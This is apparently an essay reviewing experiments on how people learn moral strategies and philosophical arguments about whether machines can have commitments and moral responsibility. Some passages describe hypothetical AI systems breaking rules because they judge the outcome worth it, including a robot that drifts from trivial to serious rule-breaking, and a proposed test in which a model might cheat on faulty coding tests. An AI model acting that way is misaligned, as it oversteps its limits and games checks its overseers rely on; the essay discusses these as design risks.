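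The table gives the estimated share of participants that each kind of model explained best across the second, third and fourth experiments.

| | Cost-benefit reasoning worked | Rules worked |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about strategies | 85.5–92.5% | 27.9–41.9% |
| Learned about acts | 5.0–11.1% | 53.5–67.3% |
| Did not learn | 2.5–5.4% | 3.4–4.8% |

Strategy learning was therefore very common in one world but not in the other. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, while there are many moral rules. Someone who sees honesty succeed may come to trust the rule "tell the truth" without becoming surer of "do not kill".

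This is plausible, but none of the six models learns about particular rules. When rules worked, not acting was the successful choice in eight of the 13 dilemmas, so people who had learned to trust several separate prohibitions could look as if they had learned not to act. Some evidence suggests that people can learn particular rules from feedback. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports that participants learned arbitrary moral rules within 30 trials and kept using them after the feedback stopped.

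Because so few people failed to learn, Maier and colleagues conclude that at most 5% are strictly deontological, meaning they would keep following rules however badly this had turned out. This conclusion seems too strong, because a person could hold an absolute rule against killing and still learn from experience when to lie or buy stolen records.

### Do the lessons carry over?

Strategy learning should also affect choices unrelated to the specific dilemmas people faced. After the dilemmas, people in the condition where cost-benefit reasoning worked agreed more with statements that it can be right to harm some people to help others. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.42 in the second and 0.52 in the third.

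In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and a charity that supports conventional medical research. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision with real money. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked gave the first charity an average of £97.70, and the others gave it £86.73. This difference was barely significant. In the third experiment, 834 people each made three donation decisions, and the difference across all participants was not significant.

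The effects were clearer among people whose choices gave strong evidence of strategy learning. The fourth experiment tested only these people. To guard against participants trying to please the researchers, it had them work through the dilemmas in a study run from Los Angeles. They then received an invitation to an apparently unrelated study of donations run from London, which they started about two hours later on average. Participants from the two worlds still differed in both their convictions and their donations.

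Some of the difference between the two groups of strategy learners, however, may have existed before the experiment. A person who has always leaned towards cost-benefit reasoning is more likely to look like a strategy learner in the world that rewards it, and a person attached to rules is more likely to look like one in the other world. The models without learning should filter out some of these people but probably not all. Comparing everyone who was randomly assigned avoids the problem, and those comparisons give much stronger evidence of a change in stated convictions than of a change in donations.

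### Is strategy learning model-based?

The model-based version fitted most of the strategy learners better. In the second experiment, participants also judged new dilemmas, and they expected better results from the kind of act that had worked for them before. Their feelings about imagining a harmless violent act, such as firing a prop gun at a fellow actor, did not differ, though a difference would have been a sign of model-free learning. But 13 written stories were unlikely to change an aversion built up over a lifetime. Maier and colleagues also point out that their model-free learner used people's exact ratings while the model-based one used only whether an outcome was good or bad, so the comparison did not isolate the type of learning.

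*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) uses a task designed to separate the two kinds of learning. A runaway wagon carries explosives and dangerous germs, and 130 participants each decided 125 times where to send it. One track leads to a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of them. The other track is closed, and a colleague is working on it. Rules against killing and ignoring closure signs favour the reservoir, while cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track because an explosion there would be expected to kill fewer people. On 30% of trials, a computer error sends the wagon down the track the participant did not choose. Each track also has some chance that nobody is harmed, and this chance changes gradually during the task.

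The errors show how people learn. Suppose a man starts with all values at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. He chooses the closed track, but an error sends the wagon to the reservoir. The reservoir stays intact, which counts as 1. A model-free learner raises the value of the choice he made to 0.5 and is more likely to repeat it. A model-based learner raises the value of the reservoir to 0.5 and works out which choice is most likely to send the wagon there. Choosing the reservoir is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and choosing the closed track is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so he is more likely to switch.

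Participants showed both kinds of learning. When the wagon went where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the rates were 88.6% and 88.7%, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning roughly cancelled out. In a model that mixes them, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

These effects are small, since people repeated their choice nearly nine times out of ten regardless of the outcome. The dilemma was always the same, so participants may have learned which track to choose, or even which key to press, instead of which strategy to trust. The experiment shows that people use both methods when they learn from moral outcomes, but it does not show which method they use to learn about strategies.

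### An agent that learns how to decide

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, had already proposed an artificial agent based on strategy learning and meta-control, which means deciding how to decide. The agent can follow moral rules or weigh costs and benefits, and it learns from experience how much to rely on each. They report that this design described how people learned in a large online experiment, and suggest that it could make AI systems safer.

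A care-home robot might have a rule against entering bedrooms uninvited, but sometimes go in because it predicts that doing so will do more good than harm. If residents are upset each time, the robot lowers the value it assigns to cost-benefit reasoning and follows its rules more closely. It also becomes less willing to break rules where a mistake would be more serious, such as one against telling visitors about a resident's illness.

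The same generalisation can also be dangerous. A robot that has often broken trivial rules with good results might start to break important ones. Its designers could have it learn a separate value for each kind of situation, but then it would lose much of the benefit of learning about strategies.

Rare disasters are another difficulty. Suppose breaking a safety rule turns out well 99 times in 100, with a rating of 0.5, and ends in catastrophe once. An agent that has broken the rule 20 times has an 82% chance of having seen no catastrophe. If the worst possible rating is −1, as on the human participants' scale, the average rating even over a very long experience is about 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.485, so the agent would keep breaking the rule. Designers would need a scale that gives catastrophes far more weight, or some rules that experience cannot override, like Olson's axioms. They would also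 have to decide who supplies the ratings, since people in the experiments judged the outcomes for themselves.

### Learning to avoid hurting other people

The studies so far used imaginary victims, but *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used real electric shocks. Its 36 participants chose between two pictures, each of which usually led to one of two coloured "zones" but led to the other about 30% of the time. They then chose between two boxes, which produced either a shock or no shock. In some blocks the participant would receive the shocks, and in others a stranger would. At the end, the researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks accumulated for each person.

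Participants used both model-based and model-free learning, whether they could hurt themselves or the stranger. When the stranger was at risk, however, they were more likely to abandon a choice that had just led to pain, even if the pain followed a rare transition. The best-fitting model had different learning rates for pain and its absence, and its weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when participants could hurt themselves and 0.45 when they could hurt the stranger.

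Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people avoid harming others more automatically because avoiding such harm matters so much for social life. Another possible explanation is that model-based learning takes effort and people make less effort for strangers, but participants took equally long to choose in both conditions, and their behaviour after painless outcomes did not differ. The weight may also exaggerate the difference between the conditions, because it treats more of one kind of learning as less of the other. A separate analysis that measured the two kinds independently found more model-free behaviour for the stranger but no less model-based behaviour.

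In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward, followed the prediction error whether the participant or the stranger was at risk. Activity in a cluster in the thalamus and caudate rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the participant unexpectedly escaped one. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex was more active when people repeated a choice that had just spared the stranger. This difference was larger in people who learned about the stranger in a more model-free way.

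The study gives Cushman's theory mixed support. As the theory predicts, people who firmly rejected harming one person to help several were more model-free when learning to protect the stranger (a correlation of 0.37). The theory also links model-free learning with an aversion to harmful acts themselves, but in the experiment, several signs of model-free learning were instead correlated with judging acts by how much suffering they cause. With 36 participants, correlations of this size are too uncertain to show whether the theory is right.

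### One's own money against someone else's pain

Avoiding a shock to a stranger cost Lockwood's participants nothing. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, added a temptation. One symbol usually earned the participant more money and gave another person a painful shock. The other usually earned less money and gave a mild shock. Each of these results occurred 80% of the time, independently of the other, and participants had ten trials to learn the pattern. They saw the shocks as videos of someone's face. (The videos were recordings, and nobody was being shocked.)

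Of the 79 online participants, 29 clearly favoured the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. The researchers then adapted a test in which psychologists spoil a food that rats have learned to work for. After the tenth trial, the researchers announced that there would be no more money, or no more shocks, and watched what people chose next.

Suppose a man gives money a weight of 0.9 and the other person's pain a weight of 0.1, and good and bad results count as 1 and −1. On average, the lucrative symbol is worth 0.6 in money and −0.6 in pain, and the considerate symbol is worth the opposite. When the money stops, three models make different predictions:

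- The first stores a single total for each symbol, 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the lucrative one and −0.48 for the other. It cannot subtract the money, so he keeps choosing the lucrative symbol.
- The second stores money and pain separately at full size and applies the weights only when he chooses. Only pain now matters, at −0.6 against 0.6, so he switches firmly to the considerate symbol.
- The third also stores them separately but applies the weights as he learns. The stored values for pain are only −0.06 and 0.06, so he chooses almost at random.

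The three models fitted the first ten trials about equally well. The researchers left the eleventh trial out of the fitting, which made it a stricter test because the models had to predict new behaviour. On that trial, people who had lost the outcome they cared about moved to roughly 50%, as the third model predicted. People in the scanner who gave money more weight also paid less to reduce someone's pain in a different task, but questionnaires about empathy did not predict how much they paid.

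The result is less decisive about when the weights apply. Fornari and colleagues programmed the second model to drop its weights on the eleventh trial because there was no longer any conflict. If it had kept them, its predictions would have been almost the same as the third model's. People may therefore have learned accurately about the other person's pain but not cared much about it when they chose. Their own estimates are some evidence against this, because they reported the odds more accurately for the outcome they favoured.

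The researchers also scanned 25 people. Activity in a brain network that responds to seeing others in pain tracked unexpected shocks about as strongly in participants who cared more about money as in those who cared more about pain. In part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, the signal for unexpected shocks was stronger in people who gave pain more weight. This suggests that selfish participants registered the other person's pain but gave it little value. But only three of the 27 people in this version of the experiment clearly preferred the money, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of selfishness on the pain network.

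### Do these two studies conflict?

Lockwood and colleagues found that people rely more on model-free learning when others might suffer. Fornari and colleagues found that people adjust at once when an outcome disappears, which psychologists usually take as a sign that behaviour is not model-free.

The two experiments tested different abilities. Lockwood's participants had to remember which choice usually led to which zone, and to credit the right choice after a rare transition. Fornari's participants had to remember what kind of outcome each symbol brought, which someone can do without being able to track transitions. Fornari and colleagues suggest that people represent the nature of the outcomes but avoid the demanding reasoning that rare transitions require.

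The learner in Fornari's best model is model-free, meaning that it needs no map of the task. It keeps two running averages for each symbol, one for money and one for pain, updates both by prediction error, and can ignore one of them when instructed. The studies also differ in that Lockwood's compared oneself with a stranger, while Fornari's had no condition in which the participant received the shocks. A task with rare transitions, two kinds of outcome and an announcement that one of them will stop could test whether the same people can both use a map of the task and ignore an outcome when told it will stop.

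### Learning what counts as a fair offer

People can learn a standard from a series of outcomes, as well as which choices work. In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange*, Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague (2013) scanned 127 people as they responded to 60 offers in the ultimatum game, each supposedly from a new partner dividing $20. The offers averaged $4, $8 or $12, and the average changed halfway through without warning. For instance, one group's offers went from high to medium, and another's from low to medium.

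The model is a Bayesian observer that starts by expecting $10, with as much confidence as if it had already seen four offers. After 30 offers of $4, it expects (4 × 10 + 30 × 4)/34, or about $4.70. After 30 offers of $12, it expects about $11.80. An offer of $8 is therefore about $3.30 above what the model expects after the low offers and about $3.80 below what it expects after the high ones. Xiang and colleagues call this difference a norm prediction error.

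To predict choices, the model subtracts a penalty from the value of an offer for each dollar it is below the norm, and a smaller penalty for each dollar above it. With penalties of 3 and 0.5, and after each person's norm has adjusted to include the new offer, $8 is worth about 6.4 to the person used to low offers and about −3 to the person used to high ones. The first should accept and the second should usually refuse. People used to low offers and people used to high ones did reject identical offers at different rates. People's ratings of how they felt also followed the norm prediction error (a correlation of 0.62), as did activity in the ventral striatum, the anterior insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

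Whether these people learned a norm is debatable. They learned which offers were common, but nobody told them what partners ought to offer. Someone who refuses $8 after a run of $12 offers may be demanding fair treatment or may just be disappointed. Using a computer that people know makes random offers would help to distinguish these explanations, because people can be disappointed by a computer without thinking that it owes them anything.

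Other people's conduct can also change how people value their own options. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) had participants play a cheating game among honest and then dishonest people, or the reverse. Participants cheated more among dishonest people but did not cheat less among honest people. In the best model, learning that others had cheated biased how participants valued their choices. This bias involved the lateral prefrontal cortex and depended on how conformist each person was, but no single brain region carried it across the whole group.

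### Evidence from brain injuries

In *Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices*, Gu and colleagues (2015) tested whether people need these regions to adapt to a norm. They combined computational modelling with a study of patients, seven of whom had damage to the insula. According to the summary in *Judging and adapting to norm violations engage different brain regions* (Bownds, 2015), people need the insula to adapt when offers differ from what they expect. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could still adapt, but they were less sensitive to fairness and more likely to accept the most unfair offers. This suggests that people need the insula to update a norm and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to care about it.

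Other lesion studies suggest that this division is too simple. *Neural components of altruistic punishment* describes an earlier study by Koenigs and Tranel in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides accepted fewer unfair offers, the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found. Nitsch, Strenger and colleagues (2021), in *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula*, tested 30 patients with insula damage and found that they minded less about getting the smaller share, so the insula seems to matter for valuing fairness too. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, link the prefrontal region to learning. Both regions are probably necessary for normal behaviour in these tasks, but which computation each performs is much less certain.

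### Simpler explanations and real consequences

All these studies choose the best of a short list of models, and a model missing from the list may explain the choices better. Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have used a simple rule, such as picking a symbol at random and switching after a certain number of bad outcomes. One of Lockwood's participants might have decided never to repeat a choice that had just hurt the stranger. Her choices in those blocks would look entirely model-free, even though she was following an explicit moral rule and storing no values. Asking people to explain their choices, or changing the task so that the rule and the stored values would lead to different choices, would help identify such people.

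The tasks also give people unusually good evidence about the outcomes of their choices. A participant in a scanner sees the result of a choice within seconds and can make the same choice dozens of times, whereas the hungry man may never find out who paid for the sandwich. When outcomes are late or hidden, people have to learn from other sources, such as what others say, so the weight they give to outcomes in the laboratory may not reflect how much outcomes matter elsewhere. Maier and colleagues think the closest everyday equivalent to their experiment is a story in which breaking a rule ends well or badly. If so, people may learn a good deal about moral strategies from fictional outcomes.

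Maier and colleagues also decided in advance which strategy would succeed, and made it succeed every time. They report preliminary results suggesting that people still learn when the better strategy works only 70% of the time. Their experiments show that experience can make people rely more or less on rules, but not which effect it has in ordinary life. Outcomes also cannot teach a person everything, since participants had to think the deaths on the ferry were bad before they could learn from them.

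In ordinary life, people also choose which outcomes they see. Suppose that breaking a certain rule for a good cause works 70% of the time. Three people in ten will have a bad result the first time they try it. Some of them will never try again, so they won't discover that they were unlucky. Someone whose first attempts go well will keep going and learn the true odds. Two people who face the same odds and learn in the same way could therefore end up disagreeing about whether the rule should ever be broken.

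## Whether modelled self-control makes a moral agent

People can reasonably blame a hungry man for stealing a sandwich, but nobody would blame a computer simulation of him. A program might explain human self-control, have self-control itself, or be responsible for what it does, and doing one of these does not guarantee that it does the others.

### Explaining self-control, having it and answering for it

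Ojima and Ikeda's inequality predicts who will bind themselves to honesty, but an inequality has no temptations to resist, so it has no self-control itself. Running programs are harder to judge, because simulating a process sometimes reproduces it, as when a simulated calculator adds, and sometimes doesn't, as when a simulated storm makes nothing wet. In Gomez and Sun's Clarion, numbers stand for drives and a procedure weighs them against effort. If the numbers amount to drives, the simulated students control themselves. If they only describe the drives of real students, the simulation is more like the storm, and describes self-control without having it. Clarion is equally useful as a model of people in both cases.

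Most people think dogs have some self-control but no moral responsibility. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that some dogs resist considerable temptation to take food from the table. Owners may reward or scold a dog to change its behaviour, but resentment would be out of place. The guilty look that some owners cite as counterevidence also appears when dogs have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding.

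Most philosophers accept at least two conditions for responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The agent must have the right sort of control over its actions, and it must know what it is doing and which moral reasons apply. A dog that resists eating a roast has some of this control but probably lacks most of this knowledge.

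### The Parks case

In May 1987 Kenneth Parks fell asleep at home in Pickering, Ontario. He then drove 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, stabbed his mother-in-law to death, and drove to a police station to say that he had killed someone. The trial court acquitted him because he had been asleep throughout, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

Canadian law calls such a state automatism. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* quotes the Supreme Court's earlier definition, of someone who, "though capable of action, is not conscious of what he is doing". The judges had to decide whether Parks's acts were simply involuntary, in which case he would go free, or came from a disease of the mind, leaving him only an insanity defence. In their paper *R. v. Parks*, Spitz and Grant (1993) thought the judges clarified the law poorly, so the facts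 of the case are more useful to philosophers than the court's reasoning.

While asleep, Parks steered a car, found a knife and reached his destination. Bello and Bridewell point out that the standard textbook definition of a rational agent, one that picks the action with the best expected performance given what it knows, does not distinguish him from a man who does the same things awake. Parks was not aware of his actions and could not veto them. Bello and Bridewell think he could have stopped if he had been able to consider the act and his norms together. They require the same awareness of AI systems, and they also require that an agent can reliably bring its behaviour into line with obligations it has considered. By this standard, a robot that was highly skilled at picking locks might be no more accountable than Parks.

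The case shows that competent behaviour is not enough for responsibility, but it does not show which missing ability matters most. Sleep left Parks unable to weigh his reasons or stop himself, and he may also have felt nothing. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) argues that people are excused because they are unaware of what they are doing, and that how their experience feels is irrelevant.

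Bello and colleagues used the case to design a simulated robot with a duty to help injured comrades. A virus makes the robot attack them whenever it forms the intention to help. One version could neither stop itself nor tell which actions were its own. It assumed that anyone who knowingly does something intended to do it, so it concluded that it had intended both to help and to harm. Another version attributed an outcome to its own intention if it had formed that intention, perceived itself acting on it, and knew of nothing else that would have caused the outcome. This version foiled the virus by monitoring and controlling its own actions.

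The robot was resisting outside interference, whereas a tempted person has to resist an impulse of his own. But the simulation does include how an agent represents an action as its own, which Bello and Bridewell's theory of attention leaves out. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess. He could fix it only when he realised that the torn bag was in his own trolley. Similarly, a robot that knows "the machine in aisle three is stealing" will not stop unless it also knows that it is that machine.

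### The functional case

Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and how it combines with other states to produce behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot is running out of power beside an unguarded charger in a private garage. Its low battery triggers a routine for plugging in at the nearest socket, but its norm against taking electricity without permission stops the routine. A functionalist could say that the robot has controlled itself, whether or not it felt anything.

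Semler (2025) makes a similar argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* about moral agency, roughly the ability to act for moral reasons and be responsible for one's actions. Semler considers four abilities it requires, beginning with intentional action. Beliefs, desires and intentions can guide action without any particular feeling, as when someone wants a pen to write on a whiteboard.

The robot would also need moral concepts. It could know that people try to avoid pain and that causing pain is usually bad, even if it did not know what pain feels like. It would have to respond to moral reasons, which means noticing them, weighing them, and deciding differently when they change. Finally, it would need moral understanding. The garage robot would have to explain why taking the electricity is wrong, and see that the same reason applies to taking water from a garden tap but not to using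 a charger with a sign inviting people to use it.

Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and memory. Semler considers only access consciousness necessary for moral agency. This view fits the Parks case, because the information he needed did not reach the processes that could have stopped him.

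### Commitment as adapting to one's limits

Researchers have no dependable way to read beliefs or intentions from the inside of a neural network, so it is difficult to check whether a machine acts for moral reasons. Fleig-Goldstein proposes looking for commitments in its behaviour instead. He shares Millière's worry that AI training produces only shallow habits of compliance, and thinks an agent is accountable for breaking a norm only if it is committed to that norm. He starts from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that committed people are prepared to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, when they fail, and to try to do better. An agent can therefore be committed to a norm and still break it:

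| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to it | Moral agent, deserves praise | Accountable, and blameworthy unless it has an excuse |
| Not committed to it | Merely conforms, deserves no praise | Incompetent, not accountable |

According to Fleig-Goldstein, an agent is committed to a goal if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" for that goal, meaning that it keeps pursuing the goal as well as its limits allow when those limits change. These limits are facts about the system that impede its performance, such as too little memory, time or energy. For a language model, they include misleading information in the prompt. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available to a system with the same limits would serve the goal better. The capacity is unbounded if the system's strategy remains resource-rational after any change in its limits, and bounded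 if it does so only after some changes.

Suppose the delivery robot has a 30-kilometre round and a battery that lasts 40 kilometres. Its goal is to deliver everything, preferably by the shortest route, without taking power it has no permission to use. Engineers then replace the battery with one that lasts 20 kilometres. A robot that keeps to the shortest route runs out of power after 20 kilometres and plugs in at the private garage. A better robot takes a 34-kilometre route that passes a public charger after 15 kilometres. When the engineers put the old battery back, it returns to the shorter route, which shows a meta-reflective capacity, at least for changes of battery. If it had kept making the detour with the large battery, it would have adapted to a new difficulty but missed an opportunity to improve.

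Fleig-Goldstein counts steady performance as evidence only if a change made the task harder and the system had to compensate. This excludes objects such as a brick, which never steals electricity no matter what anyone does to it.

He thinks the capacity is sufficient for a commitment because being committed means persisting despite setbacks and improving when possible, and a system with this capacity does both. He thinks it is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as a goal becomes difficult has at most a flimsy aspiration, and he compares such a system to a fair-weather friend.

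One commitment is stronger than another if the conditions under which it fails are a proper subset of those under which the other fails. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is therefore more committed than one who would also eat it to avoid being rude. This definition does not rank a vegan who would give in only to hunger against one who would give in only to embarrassment.

An agent needs more than a weak commitment to be responsible. Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the limits that caused them, mainly by whether the agent could reasonably have improved those limits. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because of stress at work deserves a fine, but people can forgive him. One who repeatedly drives drunk should lose his licence, because he has shown that he is not a competent driver. An AI system would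 be responsible if its failures came only from limits that people consider excusable or forgivable. Since machines fail in ways that people do not, society would have to decide which of their limits to excuse or forgive.

### How to test for a commitment

An experimenter can make a goal harder or easier to achieve and see whether the system changes its strategy. If its performance stays the same, signs of extra effort, such as longer computing time, can be informative. Fleig-Goldstein compares two early language models. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6 but often changed its answer when a user insisted that it was 7, whereas GPT-4 kept its correct answer. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 had a limited commitment to rational norms. He contrasts GPT-4 with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant.

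A fixed habit of rejecting false corrections would also explain GPT-4's answer, so a good test should block the usual response. An experimenter could run a moral version by repeating Vaid's coding experiments without giving Claude Opus 5.5 a way to report the faulty test. A committed agent should then find another honest option, such as submitting correct code and accepting failure, whereas an agent with only a habit of reporting might cheat.

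Similar tests could distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to a norm with exceptions. Suppose two people would eat meat if starving on a desert island, but only one thinks this would be wrong. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that training in self-control would change the behaviour of the person who thinks it wrong, but not the other's. He says the same of a documentary that boosts motivation, but a moving documentary might also persuade the other person that the exception was wrong. Experimenters would need to know whether they had helped someone act on an existing commitment or created a new commitment.

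A strict test also requires the experimenter to know the best strategy available to a system with given limits. Finding that strategy is feasible for a delivery route, but nobody can list every honest way out of a conflict between duties. Fleig-Goldstein says that observing a meta-reflective capacity proves that a limited commitment exists and leaves only its extent uncertain. This is true only if the capacity is sufficient for a commitment.

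### A deceptive recycler, an addict and a thief

One possible counterexample to sufficiency is a man who recycles so that his neighbours will trust him and he can defraud them. If the bins are moved further away, he walks further, and if he breaks his leg, he pays someone to carry the bottles. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that this man is committed to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceiving people. But he lacks the readiness to criticise himself that Bilgrami requires, since he would not care if he put a bottle in the wrong bin unseen. According to the table, he would also earn praise for recycling, which he does not seem to deserve.

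An experimenter could expose him by sending the neighbours away, but this would change his incentives, and the definition covers only his internal limits. Fleig-Goldstein's test therefore needs to vary outside rewards as well, to separate people who have internalised a norm from people who find it useful.

He is similarly generous to machines. He thinks a smart toaster has a weak commitment to toasting if it keeps making toast when someone unplugs it, fetches bread when it has none, and orders more when the bread box is empty. This is harmless as long as weak commitments carry no responsibility, but it means the word "commitment" does not by itself imply any grasp of a norm.

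The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "unwilling addict" hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist, but always takes the drug. He may seem to be committed without having the capacity. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the craving is a limit, and that the addict's commitment would show if a treatment weakened the craving. Real addiction seems to fit this reply fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people with addictions forgo drugs for modest rewards and often stop for days or weeks.

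A professional thief is a more serious problem for the claim that responsibility requires commitment. He understands the norm against stealing and could follow it, but does not care about it. Most people would blame him more than a thief who struggled and gave in, but the table classes him as incompetent and not accountable. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that his theory has no place for competent people who are beyond reform. He would still allow prison to exclude dangerous people, but not because they deserve it.

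At one point he requires only that a responsible AI be capable of commitment to the relevant norms. This would let him blame a thief who could become committed to honesty but has not. But then a system that lacks a commitment could still be responsible, so the test would have to be whether it could acquire one.

### Does responsibility require consciousness?

The philosopher Neil Levy holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of at least some of the facts that make it morally important (Caruso, 2015, *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*). He relies on global workspace theory, which LIDA also uses. In this account, conscious information reaches the rest of the mind, so a person can check an act against their other values. Parks acted on stored routines without this check. An artificial system might meet Levy's condition if enough of its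 processes shared the relevant information, and ARCADIA's shared store could be a starting point.

Levy's condition may excuse too many people. In an example by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work but drives past the shop thinking about a paper he is writing. He is not conscious of his promise as he passes, yet he seems to owe an apology. The University of Oxford's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, a summary of Levy's book, notes that people are responsible less often on his view than we might have thought.

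One way to hold Randy responsible is to count directing attention as a form of control. In a leading model of attention, the brain assigns a priority to each thing a person might attend to, based on how valuable attending to it is likely to be. These priorities usually respond to the person's aims, though Randy's failed to change when he reached the shop. If this is enough control for responsibility, a robot with similar control of its attention might be responsible for some things it fails to notice.

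Carissa Véliz thinks moral agency requires more than awareness. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) describes a "moral zombie", a creature that acts exactly as a moral person would but feels nothing. Véliz thinks it could not be a moral agent, because understanding what it means to hurt someone requires some experience of pain or pleasure. If a woman says "you're standing on my foot, and it hurts", a zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Its values would be a list of items, each with a number for its importance.

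Véliz also doubts that rules can replace this understanding. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, but it is sometimes right to make a child cry by vaccinating them. The programmer could add an exception, but the robot would still fail in cases nobody had foreseen.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That part of the argument is outdated, because people now often change what a language model does by giving it reasons. This doesn't affect the claim about feeling, because a system could respond to an argument without feeling anything.

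Semler replies that people understand many harms without experiencing them. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why a refugee's situation matters morally, and people can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what an octopus feels. Semler also imagines a zombie that hurts someone, then explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. It is hard to see why the zombie should escape responsibility just because it does not share the victim's pain.

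Véliz answers the examples about people by saying that these people have all felt some kind of pleasure and pain and can extend this experience to others. Semler admits that nobody has yet found an entity with moral understanding and no feelings at all, so the argument is partly speculative.

Requiring feeling could exclude people too, because if only conscious acts counted, they would not be responsible for what they do without conscious thought. Véliz can avoid this by requiring only that the agent be able to feel, even if feeling plays no part in some acts. She would then have to explain why an ability that contributed nothing to an act makes the agent responsible for it. One possible answer is that past feelings taught the agent what harm means, but a machine might learn this from people's descriptions.

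### Control over one's own aims

A program that plays Space Invaders may save the Earth's cities many times without deserving praise, and one explanation is that its designers chose its goal. Véliz similarly objects that a killer robot cannot reflect on its purpose and become a pacifist. Bello and Bridewell's highest level of control would partly answer this objection, because an agent at that level can examine its norms and set some of them aside.

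Philosophers disagree about how much control agents must have over their aims to be responsible. On a moderate view, they must be able to criticise and revise those aims. Some programs already do this in a narrow way. The learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model gives more weight to strangers after it becomes attached to one of them, although its designers chose the procedure for these changes.

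A stricter view is that agents must be the original source of their aims. If a woman chooses to be honest because she values other people's trust, she would also have to have chosen that value, on the basis of earlier values that she had chosen too, and so on without end. Nobody can meet this requirement, so it would exclude people as well as machines. The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts that moral responsibility is impossible for this reason. Anyone who thinks that people are sometimes responsible needs a weaker requirement, and has to consider whether a machine could also meet it.

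Where an aim came from may still affect how blame is shared. If a company deliberately builds a robot to steal, the company is to blame even if the robot could have revised its aim. This need not excuse the robot, just as hiring a thief does not excuse the thief.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments can show whether a system notices moral reasons, applies them to new cases and adapts when its limits change. Studies of people born unable to feel pain could also help test Véliz's claim that understanding why it is wrong to hurt others requires first-hand experience of pain, although these people have other unpleasant feelings to draw on. Véliz cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This is only a correlation, and Semler notes that psychopaths also have other problems governing themselves, which might explain their conduct.

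Véliz and Semler could agree about everything a robot does, and that it feels nothing, and still disagree about whether it is responsible. They disagree partly about what blame is for. If blaming someone means asking for an explanation, repairs and better conduct, a robot without feelings might be able to respond properly. If it means making the wrongdoer feel guilty or suffer, blaming the robot is pointless. Similarly, tests can show why a self-driving car missed a sign, but not whether people should forgive that kind of mistake.

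Véliz's practical worry is easier to investigate. She thinks that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who design and use them escape blame, and so encourage recklessness. Researchers could describe the same accident to two groups of mock jurors, calling the system a responsible agent for one group and a tool for the other. They could then compare how much compensation each group demands from the company that built it.
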